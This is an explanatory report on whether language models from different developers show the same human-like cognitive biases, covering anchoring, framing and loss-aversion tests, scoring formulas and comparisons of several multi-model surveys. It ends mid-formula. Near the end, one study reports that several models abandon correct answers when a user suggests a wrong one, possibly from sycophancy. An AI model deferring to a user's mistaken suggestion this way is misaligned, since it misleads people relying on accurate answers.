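# Do language models from different developers share the same human-like cognitive biases?

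## What is a cognitive bias in a language model, and what would it mean for models to share one?

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgment caused by something irrelevant to the answer, or a systematic departure from logic or probability. For example, someone who guesses higher whenever a large number is in view has a bias, but someone whose errors scatter randomly around the truth does not.

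Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from text that people wrote. Since about 2022, researchers have given these models the classic experiments on human judgment, and the answers often contain mistakes that resemble human ones. Several companies build such models, each with its own design and training. Whether their models make the same mistakes depends a good deal on what "the same" means and how researchers measure bias in a program.

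### The human biases

Most of the tests go back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people estimate quantities and probabilities with heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but fail in predictable ways.

One such failure is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a starting number. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. Then they asked the subjects to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among people who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

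Representativeness is the habit of judging how likely something is to belong to a category by how much it resembles the category's typical member. Tversky and Kahneman gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each was to describe an engineer. They told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told the other group the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds of "engineer" should be (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high in the first pool, whatever the sketch contains. The two groups gave essentially the same answers. Both groups answered 50 percent even for a sketch with no useful information.

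The best-known example of framing comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Participants chose between two programs to combat an "unusual Asian disease" expected to kill 600 people. When the sure option read "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same option read "400 people will die", 22 percent chose it. This effect is called risky-choice framing, because the wording changes people's willingness to gamble even though the outcomes and probabilities stay the same. The proposed explanation is that each additional life saved or lost matters less to people than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which makes the sure option more attractive, while 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, which makes the gamble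 more attractive.

Loss aversion, described in the same article, is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. For example, people are reluctant to accept a fair coin toss that would win them $100 on heads and lose them $100 on tails. It is a mistake to choose differently just because the same outcome is described as a loss instead of a gain, though disliking losses is not a mistake in itself.

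*The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) proposes that people consult their feeling that a thing is good or bad instead of weighing its pros and cons. This feeling, called "affect", often comes before any deliberate thought. In an experiment reported in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000), students read a paragraph about the good safety record of nuclear power. Their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph was written to address only risk.

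None of these effects holds for everybody. More than a quarter of the people who read about lives saved still took the gamble, and the paragraphs that Finucane and colleagues used changed the targeted judgment in only half of all attempts. A human bias is a tendency in a group, so a "human-like" bias in a model can only mean a tendency in the same direction as most people's.

### How developers build a model

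Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer repeatedly adjusts the model so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. *Language models and psychological sciences* explains that the result is a statistical model that gives a probability for every possible next word, given the words before it. Nobody writes rules about anchors or lives saved into the program, so if a habit of this kind is present after pretraining, the model picked it up while learning to predict text.

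After pretraining, a model is a base model. It continues text, so when given a question it may answer, or it may produce more questions of the same sort. Instruction tuning makes it more like an assistant by training it on example requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people (or other models standing in for them) compare candidate answers, and the developer trains the model toward the kind they prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers also train the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it a reasoning model. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

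A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and much of their training, usually in several sizes. Examples are Llama (from Meta), Qwen (from Alibaba) and Gemma (from Google). *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) covers 45 models, but many of them come from the same families, and agreement within a family is weaker evidence of a general pattern than agreement across families.

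### The matched pair and the bias score

To find a bias, researchers usually write two prompts, a control and a treatment, that differ only in the feature expected to cause the bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests for anchoring with a scenario in which a marketing manager has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service. The control prompt asks what percentage to allocate. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 percent, then asks the same question. The model answers each prompt separately, so neither answer can influence the other.

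Suppose a model answers 200 such pairs with an anchor of 80 percent. Its average allocation is 40 percent in the control condition and 52 percent in the treatment condition. The anchor raised the average by 12 points on a 100-point scale, so the bias score is +0.12. The score is positive because the average moved toward the anchor, as people's answers do. If the treatment average had been 31 percent, the score would have been −0.09, a shift away from the anchor. A score near zero means no systematic shift.

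One could also divide the 12 points by the 40 points between the control answer and the anchor, which gives the same model a score of 0.30. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) proposed an early bias score for language models, and scoring rules now vary. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) scales the difference to lie between −1 and 1, and Malberg and colleagues do the same with a different formula. *CogBias* (2026) reports shifts in judgment in percentage points. Changing the rule usually preserves a score's sign but not its size, so a 0.3 in one study and a 0.1 in another don't show that the first model is three times as biased.

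When logic or probability determines the right answer, a single question can expose some biases without a control prompt. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* uses logic and probability as its standard of rationality.

A bias score measures the average difference in a model's behavior between two prompts, but it does not show what caused the difference. Psychologists attribute anchoring in people to adjustment that stops too soon, and the affect heuristic to feelings. A model that rates nuclear power as more beneficial after reading a paragraph on safety reproduces the human pattern, but the pattern alone does not establish that the model felt anything. It might come from learned associations between words, memory of a famous experiment, or a reasonable guess that the person asking wants a favorable answer.

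The same gap between behavior and process exists in research on people. Earlier work had shown that people tend to judge risky things as having little benefit. Finucane and colleagues did not treat that correlation as proof that feelings drove the judgments, since people might have been calculating a net value. They therefore gave some subjects only about five seconds to answer, reasoning that time pressure would leave less room for calculation. The correlation grew stronger, though in one of the main comparisons the difference only approached statistical significance. If behavior alone does not establish the process in humans, a score from a matched pair will not establish it in a model. Itzhak and colleagues draw a related distinction between "observed" bias, which appears in a model's outputs, and "latent" bias, a hypothesized internal pattern acquired in pretraining. Even a latent bias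 need not resemble any human mental process.

### Three ways for models to agree

Suppose that models from several developers all take the same tests. The claim that they share their biases uniformly can then mean that every model leans in the same direction on each bias. It can mean that every model leans by the same amount. Or it can mean that the models have the same bias profile, where a profile is the list of one model's scores on many biases. Two profiles match when the same biases are strong, and the same ones weak, in both models. These invented scores show how far the meanings can come apart:

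| | Anchoring | Framing | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Model C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Every number is positive, so the three models agree in direction, and all of them show all three human biases. They differ in size, with the anchor moving Model A six times as far as Model B. They also differ in which biases are strongest. Anchoring is the strongest bias in Model A and the weakest in Model B, while Model C is most prone to representativeness, which Model A barely shows. The correlation between any two rows is about −0.5, so knowing where one model is strongly biased would, if anything, mislead us about where another is.

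Two models can have the same profile of biases even if the biases differ in size. Suppose a Model D scored 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, exactly half of Model A's score on each test. The correlation between A and D would still be 1. The two models would look like they had the same tendency at different strengths, and one might hope to trace that kind of resemblance to something they have in common.

The choice of similarity measure also matters. A correlation subtracts each model's own average first, so it compares only how the scores vary around that average. Cosine similarity is also common, but it uses the raw scores and is positive whenever they are all positive. For Models A and B it is about 0.5 entirely because their scores are all positive, though that value could be mistaken for moderate agreement between their profiles.

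### The first tests, and a conjecture about text

Research on this question began with a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) treated it as a participant in a psychology experiment. One of their twelve short scenarios, the Linda problem, describes an outspoken, politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 chose the second, as most people do. It answered six of the twelve scenarios correctly, and its six wrong answers were of a kind that people commonly give.

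Binz and Schulz were cautious about this result. The scenarios are famous, so GPT-3's training data probably included them or discussions of them, a problem known as contamination. Small changes to a problem could also make GPT-3 fail. It solved a standard card puzzle, but not when the same four cards appeared in a different order. To avoid memorized stories, Binz and Schulz also tested it on choices between gambles, repeating an analysis in which Kahneman and Tversky had found six biases in people. GPT-3 showed three of them: a framing effect, a preference for certain outcomes over slightly better risky ones, and an exaggerated response to differences between small probabilities. This partial match hinted that a model might share some human biases and not others. Binz and Schulz recalled Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic until an investigator showed that it was reacting to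 the people watching.

A year later, in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and people nearly identical sets of new prompts. In one test, each had to think of a random number between 10 and 20 or between 100 and 200, then estimate how many books a bartender named John has in his house. GPT-3.5 averaged 20.83 books after a low number and 105.97 after a high one, while people averaged 22.50 and 80.50. In another test, GPT-3.5 rated a medicine 5 out of 7 when told that 70 of 100 patients had improved and 4 when told that 30 had not, in all eleven trials of each wording. People's ratings averaged 5.2 and 4.6. On both tests, the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's, and somewhat further.

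Suri and colleagues conjectured from this that patterns in human text may be enough to produce such effects, because a language model has no aversion to loss and no need to save effort, which are standard explanations of the effects in people. They also suggested that language might drive part of the effect in humans, but offered two rival explanations. One is that wording only triggers the real mental causes in people, while in models it produces the effects by itself. The other is that models form abstract concepts of their own that resemble the human causes. Their data come almost entirely from one model and are not enough to decide among these explanations.

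Other researchers soon adopted this conjecture. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) assume that biases affect what people write and that models can inherit biases from that text. Malberg and colleagues add that human-written instructions and human feedback could also pass on biases. The premise is plausible, and it seems to imply that models trained on broadly similar human text should have broadly similar biases.

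Early results did not fit that prediction neatly. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reported several human effects in GPT-3 but no anchoring, an effect that was large in GPT-3.5, though the prompts were different. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (Talboy and Fuller, 2023) compared two OpenAI models, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with Google's Bard. All three judged a shy and tidy man named Steve most likely to be a librarian, the stereotyped answer. But when asked whether a large or a small hospital would more often record days on which over 60 percent of newborns were boys, GPT-4 correctly chose the small one, where the percentage varies more by chance, while Bard and the older OpenAI model, ChatGPT-3.5, chose the large one.

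## How far do surveys of many models agree?

Most early studies tested between one and three models, which is too few to tell whether a bias is common or specific to one product. Three later surveys each tested many models on the same set of questions. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases, *The Bias is in the Details* covers 45 models and eight biases, and Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 questions to 12 models. All three found human-like biases in models from every developer they tested. They agree much less about which biases are strong in which models, or whether larger models are less biased.

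### Similar totals, different biases

Malberg and colleagues started from a published chart of 188 biases and kept the 30 that management research mentions most often, after dropping a few that they could not test or repeated others. For each bias, they wrote two templates with gaps. GPT-4o wrote 200 scenarios about managers in different industries and filled the gaps to suit each scenario, while a random generator supplied numbers such as the anchor. With five versions of the test for each bias in each scenario, there were 30,000 tests in total. The researchers checked 300 by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

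For each of the two prompts, the model under test reasons as it likes and picks one option from a scale of seven or eleven steps. In most tests the score is

score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ is the control answer, a₂ is the treatment answer, and k is either +1 or −1. The job of k is to make a positive score always mean a shift in the human direction, as *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a later study that reuses these tests, explains. Some tests have a reference point y on the scale. In those, the distances |a₁ − y₁| and |a₂ − y₂| take the place of a₁ and a₂.

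For a bias that pushes people's answers up, k is −1. A model that answers 4 in the control and 6 in the treatment then scores −(4 − 6)/6, or 0.33, while a model that moves from 1 to 3 scores 0.67. Both shifts are two steps, but the formula divides by the larger answer, so a shift near the bottom of the scale gives a larger score.

Some pairs of prompts have no neutral control. In the test for in-group bias (favoring one's own group), the model must give a reward to one of two people. The two prompts differ in which person shares a group with the model. A model that picks its fellow group member both times gets a positive score.

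If we ignore the signs of the scores and average their sizes, all 20 models fall between 0.32 and 0.41. This narrow range is weak evidence that the models share any biases, because an average that ignores direction counts noise as bias. Malberg and colleagues also scored a program that picks options at random. Its answers differ between the two prompts in no consistent direction, but its average was 0.54, higher than that of any real model.

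The signed scores are more useful, because noise cancels out in them. The random program scores close to zero on each bias. Here are some of the signed scores for one model from each of six developers, beside the unsigned average:

| Model | In-group | Survivorship | Bandwagon | Loss aversion | Framing | Unsigned average, 30 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
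| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Mistral Large | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

(Survivorship bias is the habit of drawing lessons only from the cases that succeeded. The bandwagon effect is the pull of majority opinion.)

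Of the biases in the table, the six models nearly agree only on framing. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 72B have the same unsigned average, yet Qwen is strongly loss-averse on this test and Gemini is not loss-averse at all. In-group bias varies even more across the full set of models. GPT-4o and Yi-Large, from the Chinese company 01.AI, score 0.00, while Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.85. Models from the same developer also differ, with the two larger Llama 3.1 models scoring 0.23 and 0.44.

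The models in this survey are most alike in the direction of their biases. Most average scores are positive, meaning the models usually lean the same way people do. The two clear exceptions are status quo bias, the tendency to stick with the current state of affairs, and the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. On both tests the models leaned the other way on average, toward change. Models from different developers can therefore share a tendency that people don't have, which would be hard to explain if every shared tendency came from human habits in the training text.

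### Developer and size

If biases came mainly from a developer's particular data and methods, models from the same developer should resemble each other. Malberg and colleagues checked for this by grouping models with similar average scores on the 30 biases, starting with the closest matches. The two Gemma models were close together, as were the two WizardLM models from Microsoft. But size seemed to matter too, since the two smallest Llama models formed a pair and four of the largest models, from different developers, were close together.

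This grouping is suggestive at best. Straight-line distance depends on both the pattern of the biases and their strength, so it can separate models that have the same pattern at different strengths. Models in the same group can also differ a lot on a single bias. For example, the two small Llama models score 0.04 and 0.60 on the bandwagon effect.

*The Bias is in the Details* allows a better comparison because it includes several model families in many sizes. The researchers worked with psychologists to write 220 decision scenarios by hand. They filled in each scenario in 25 ways and wrote each version at five levels of detail, from a bare question to one with background facts and advice on how to answer. This gave 27,500 prompts for each model. They ran the whole set on twenty of the models at several temperatures (the setting that controls how random the answers are), which brought the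 total to almost 2.9 million responses.

Unlike the scoring used by Malberg and colleagues, this scoring has no control prompt. Each question has an answer that the researchers regard as biased, such as choosing a surgeon with "an 83% success rate" over an equally qualified one with an 11 percent mortality rate. A program identifies which option the model's free-form reply favors. The "resistance score" is the share of replies that are not biased, so a higher score means less bias. The paper's accompanying public ranking, Bridge-AI Lab's *Ranking LLMs on Cognitive Biases*, uses the same score.

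The paper's main result is that models' average rates of biased behavior across all eight biases range from 17.8 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 percent for Qwen2.5 0.5B, the smallest Qwen model. (The "0.5B" means half a billion parameters, the adjustable values set during training.) The range is far wider on single biases. Gemma 2 27B gave no biased answers on confirmation bias, the tendency to favor what one already believes, while Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the biased answer to 87 percent of the framing questions.

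The paper does not compare developers at equal size, so the comparisons that follow are calculations made here from its published scores. Six developers had an ordinary model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, leaving aside models with extra training in reasoning:

| Model | Confirmation | Framing | Prospect theory | Interpretation | Average, 8 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
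| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

(Here "prospect theory" means avoiding a possible loss even when the gamble pays more on average. "Interpretation" means reading a good or bad meaning into an ambiguous event.)

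The six developers' averages run from 0.54 to 0.61, a gap of about 0.08. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average rises from 0.43 at half a billion parameters to 0.69 at 72 billion, a gap more than three times as large. On this evidence, a model's size predicts its overall bias better than its developer does.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters have unusually close averages. Among models with about 12 to 14 billion parameters, the averages range from 0.58 for Mistral Nemo to 0.74 for Microsoft's Phi-4, so the developer evidently can make a difference among models of similar size. That gap is still smaller than the one within the Qwen2.5 family.

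Models of similar size from different families also differ on single biases. In the table, Gemma 2 9B is the most resistant model on interpretation and the least resistant on framing and prospect theory. Across all eight biases, the gap between the highest and lowest of the six models ranges from 0.12 for anchoring to 0.44 for interpretation. Gemma and Falcon have almost the same average, but they make quite different mistakes.

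All six models nonetheless do well on confirmation and availability (judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind) and badly on framing and representativeness. The correlation between two models' eight scores ranges from 0.64 to 0.94 and averages about 0.83. Qwen2.5 7B correlates at 0.80 to 0.94 with the five models from other developers, at 0.84 with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and at only 0.46 with the half-billion-parameter one. So it resembles other developers' models of the same size about as much as it resembles the largest Qwen2.5, and much more than it resembles the smallest.

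These correlations are weaker evidence for a common bias profile than they might seem, because they are based on only eight biases and no control prompts. If the confirmation questions are easier than the framing questions, all competent models will do better on them and their scores will correlate, whatever their biases. The half-billion-parameter model may score differently only because it often fails to follow the question. The correlations are still some evidence against each developer's models having a distinctive pattern of biases, since the scores show little sign of one.

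### Preferences and beliefs

Both surveys discussed so far combine very different kinds of bias. Bini and colleagues separated two kinds. Six of their questions concern preferences, meaning how a person weighs gains, losses, risks and delays. The other ten concern beliefs, such as estimates of probability, and most of those have a statistically correct answer.

One preference question comes from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first scenario, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure $500 more and a 50 percent chance of $1,000 more. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50 percent chance of losing $1,000. Both scenarios offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure thing in the first scenario and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues classified that combination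 as human-like, choosing the sure thing both times as rational, and any other combination as a third category.

Each model was asked each question 100 times. The 12 models came from four families, each represented by a large recent model, a smaller recent one, and an older one. Between older or smaller models and newer or larger ones, answers to the two kinds of question shifted in opposite directions.

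Newer models gave more human-like answers about preferences. Claude 2 gave mainly human-like answers to one of the six questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Answers about beliefs became more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten questions correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. Across the four families, the large recent models were 27 percentage points more likely than the older ones to give a human-like answer about preferences, and 41 points more likely to give a rational answer about beliefs. Large models also gave more human-like answers about preferences and more rational answers about beliefs than small models did, although the difference in preferences was not statistically significant.

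The model families also differed. On preference questions, Gemini models were 23 points less likely than OpenAI's models to answer rationally and 17 points more likely to answer as people do. On belief questions, the Llama models stood out. They were 25 points less likely than OpenAI's to answer rationally and 21 points more likely to answer as people do. Claude did not differ significantly from OpenAI's models on either kind of question.

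By this report's count from the published results, the four large recent models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) gave the same kind of answer most of the time on only four of the 16 questions. On three of them, the shared answer was the rational one. The only human bias that all four models showed was ambiguity aversion, a preference for gambles with known odds over gambles with unknown odds, and they showed it every time.

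On the other preference questions, the four models often disagreed completely. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B never showed loss aversion, while Gemini 1.5 Pro showed it in 88 percent of its answers and Claude 3 Opus in 66 percent. On the $500 question above, Llama always gave the rational answer and the other three always gave the human-like one. Because a model usually gives the same answer each time, asking a question 100 times adds less information than it might seem to. The preference results rest on only six questions, and a different six could change them.

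Bini and colleagues therefore added two tasks from experimental economics, for the six recent models that could read graphs. (The Llama models could not.) In the first task, a model sees a chart of 40 past values and forecasts the next ones. Each value follows the rule

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + random noise

where μ is a constant and ρ says how much of one value carries over to the next. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, so they expect a high value to be followed by more high values. The smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all made this mistake. The larger models from the same companies mostly avoided it when they forecast one step ahead, but made it when they forecast five steps ahead. Here three developers' models do agree in both the direction of the error and the conditions that bring it out.

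In the second task, the models decided how much to invest in a stock after seeing a chart of its price. People invest more in stocks whose good days stand out on the chart. The larger models' investments depended more on this visual prominence than the smaller models' did, though the evidence for OpenAI's models was mixed.

Bini and colleagues suggest two explanations for the opposite trends but test neither. One is that larger and newer models rely more heavily on human feedback in training, which may teach them human preferences. The other is that more data and computing power help a model find the statistically correct answer to a belief question. The "smaller" and "larger" versions they compare also differ in more than size, and most of the parameter counts for the commercial models are unofficial estimates.

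### Where the surveys contradict each other

The three surveys differ on how a model's size affects its bias. Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size or ability and its overall bias. *The Bias is in the Details* reports that larger models are generally less biased, with most of the improvement occurring below 32 billion parameters. Bini and colleagues found that larger models were less biased in their beliefs but more biased in their preferences.

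Some of this conflict comes from the choice of models. As models grow from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, they go from barely following instructions to being competent, and almost any test score will improve along the way. Most of the models in Bini and colleagues' survey were well past that stage. The questions also differ. *The Bias is in the Details* counts choosing a sure 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average as a bias, and on such questions Qwen2.5's resistance rises from 0.41 in the smallest model to 0.63 in the largest. A model can get better at these questions by calculating averages, but that does not help in the same way with the $500 question, where the sure option and the gamble are worth the same on average.

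The surveys also seem to disagree, more worryingly, about which models are most biased. Malberg and colleagues tested eight of the same models as *The Bias is in the Details*: four Llama models, two Gemma models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B. If both surveys measure a stable property of a model, they should roughly agree on which of the eight are most biased. Another calculation made for this report suggests that they do not, since the correlation between their scores is about −0.2 for both framing and anchoring. With eight models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

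Qwen2.5 72B has nearly the highest anchoring score of the eight models in Malberg and colleagues' tests, at 0.63, but it is the least anchored of the eight in *The Bias is in the Details*, with biased answers to 24 percent of the questions. The two surveys test anchoring with different tasks. Malberg and colleagues use budget decisions by managers, which have no correct answer, while *The Bias is in the Details* often asks for estimates of real quantities, where knowledge helps. A claim that two developers' models are "equally prone to anchoring" may therefore hold for one set of questions and fail for another.

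Prompt wording also affects results within a single survey. In *The Bias is in the Details*, average resistance to availability bias rose from 0.72 with the barest prompts to 0.87 with detailed ones. Resistance to overattribution, the habit of explaining behavior by character instead of circumstances, fell from 0.67 at the first level of prompt detail to 0.52 at the third. Both shifts are about twice the difference in averages between the six developers' models in the table above.

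### How recent the tested models are

All three surveys cover models that are old by the standards of the field:

| Survey | Models, by release date |
|---|---|
| Malberg and colleagues | 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo (January version); Claude 3 Haiku (March); WizardLM-2 7B and 8x22B (April); Yi-Large (June); GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B, Gemma 2 9B and 27B, Mistral Large (July); GPT-4o (August); Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Mistral Small, Phi-3.5, Qwen2.5 72B (September) |
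| *The Bias is in the Details* | 2024: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 to 3.3, Mistral Nemo, Ministral, Phi-3.5, Phi-4, Qwen2.5, QwQ preview, Falcon 3, OLMo 2. 2025: DeepSeek-R1 versions, QwQ-32B, Cogito v1, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini |
| Bini and colleagues | 2022: GPT-3.5 Turbo. 2023: GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B. 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Haiku, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 3 8B and 70B |

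As of early December 2026, no survey appears to have tested a broad range of biases on several developers' models from the second half of the year. Recent papers are narrower, and some reuse questions from earlier work. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* takes 30 items on six biases from Malberg and colleagues' collection, and *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) adapts scenarios from the same line of work for nine biases. Any agreement between such papers and the original survey is therefore not fully independent.

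Newer work finds some common tendencies among open models, which developers publish for anyone to run. In *Biais de confirmation, de cadrage et de position dans les LLMs*, Ermakova, Firsov and Kamps (2026) tested models from the Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Llama families. They report that the models tend to reinforce assumptions in the user's question, favor whatever comes first or stands out in the prompt, and change their conclusions depending on whether the wording is positive or negative. The models' biases therefore agree in direction. The work was presented in March 2026, so it doesn't cover models released later.

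*Chain-of-Models* (2026) reports a stronger conclusion, that bias is "universal" across nine models, but its evidence does not quite support this. The study added misleading cues, such as a majority opinion or a claim from an authority, to factual questions. Accuracy ranged from 0.505 for DeepSeek-V3 with a false authority to 0.970 for Kimi-K2.5 with a distraction, and every model scored below 0.91 with at least one kind of cue. But a model could score below 0.91 because the questions are hard, so showing that the cues caused the errors requires comparing each model's accuracy with and without them.

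*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) covers a broader set of effects. Zhang and Ma gave each model information about a real person and had it answer as that person would, in 16 experiments that had produced known effects in the human group. Google's Gemma 4 31B reproduced five effects, Qwen 2.5 Max and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reproduced six each, two versions of DeepSeek V3 reproduced seven each, and DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. The largest gap, six effects, was between models from different developers, V4-Flash and Gemma. But V4-Flash also reproduced four more effects than DeepSeek's earlier models, while the other five models differed by at most two.

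The models were also sometimes less biased than people in similar ways. When one option in a repeated choice wins more often, always picking it wins more than splitting choices between the options. Most people split their choices, but all the models picked the likelier option. People also tend to continue with something because of what they have already spent on it (the sunk cost effect), while every model except V4-Flash shifted in the opposite direction. Since the models were playing a role, these results may not carry over to their ordinary answers.

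*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) comes closest to testing the newest models. It covers ten models from five developers, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but does not give release dates. It tests only three biases, and the setting is unusual. Each model had to answer questions about fictional people and events by searching a small set of documents, some of which supported a wrong answer.

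In what they call an anchoring test, Xiao and Yu changed only the order of the search results. When the document with the wrong answer came first, nine models adopted that answer clearly more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. The result for Fable 5 was uncertain because some responses were missing. When the models received all the evidence at once, without having to search, only Alibaba's Qwen3-Next still showed a clear effect of order. Almost all the models thus shifted in the same direction when they had to search, but by very different amounts.

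To test for sunk-cost bias, Xiao and Yu gave nine models a record of ten search steps that had led nowhere, and compared the results with those from an equally long neutral record. Eight of the models were less likely to switch to a better line of search after the unsuccessful record. The drop was 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next and between 4 and 17 points for the other seven. M2.5, from the Chinese company MiniMax, showed no drop.

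Results differed most between developers on the third test, in which the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure, and asked the model to check. Accuracy fell by 42 and 43.5 points in the two GPT-5.6 models, by 34 points in Qwen3-Next, and by about 21 points in M2.5 and GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. It fell by 15 points in Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 but did not detectably fall in Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Xiao and Yu treat this as a test of confirmation bias, but note that reliance on the user or sycophancy could produce the same result.

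## Does anchoring affect every model family in the same way?

Anchoring is the best candidate for a human bias that every model family shares. *The Bias is in the Details* tested similarly sized models from six developers on eight biases and found that they differed least on anchoring. Other studies have found at least some anchoring in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. However, the size of the effect varies greatly, and some of what researchers count as anchoring is a sensible response to a hint.

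### The anchoring index

The usual measure of anchoring comes from Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman's *Measures of anchoring in estimation tasks* (1995). One group sees a high anchor before giving an estimate, and another group sees a low one. The anchoring index is the gap between the groups' median estimates divided by the gap between the anchors. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the median estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the usual value for people at about 0.4 to 0.6.

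Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, takes logarithms first:

index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Suppose a museum owns 600 clocks. Jhang sets the anchors by multiplying and dividing the true value by 1.5, which gives 900 and 400 here. A model estimates 660 clocks after the high anchor and 540 after the low one. The log estimates differ by ln(660) − ln(540), or about 0.20, and the log anchors differ by ln(900) − ln(400), or about 0.81. The index is 0.20/0.81, or about 0.25, so the gap between the estimates is about a quarter of the gap between the anchors on a log scale.

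Without logarithms, the same answers give an index of 120/500, or 0.24, which is almost identical. The two versions differ more when the anchors are far apart. If the anchors are 10 and 1,000 and the estimates are 30 and 300, the plain index is 0.27 and the log index is 0.50. In the log version, a doubling counts the same from any starting value, which suits quantities that a guesser could easily get wrong by a factor of ten.

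### When it makes sense to follow the number

In one of Huang and colleagues' questions, the model has to say whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords before estimating the number. People rarely pick such numbers at random, so someone who knows nothing about fjords could reasonably conclude that the answer is probably in the thousands. Similarly, in Malberg and colleagues' marketing budget test, a question about 87 percent could be a sign of what the manager has in mind.

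A little statistics shows how far a number like this should move an estimate. Suppose that a model has its own estimate and also sees an anchor from a source that is independent and unbiased but imprecise. Let σ² be the variance of the model's own error on the log scale, and τ² the variance of the source's error. The best combination of the two is a weighted average:

ln(answer) = w × ln(anchor) + (1 − w) × ln(own estimate), where w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

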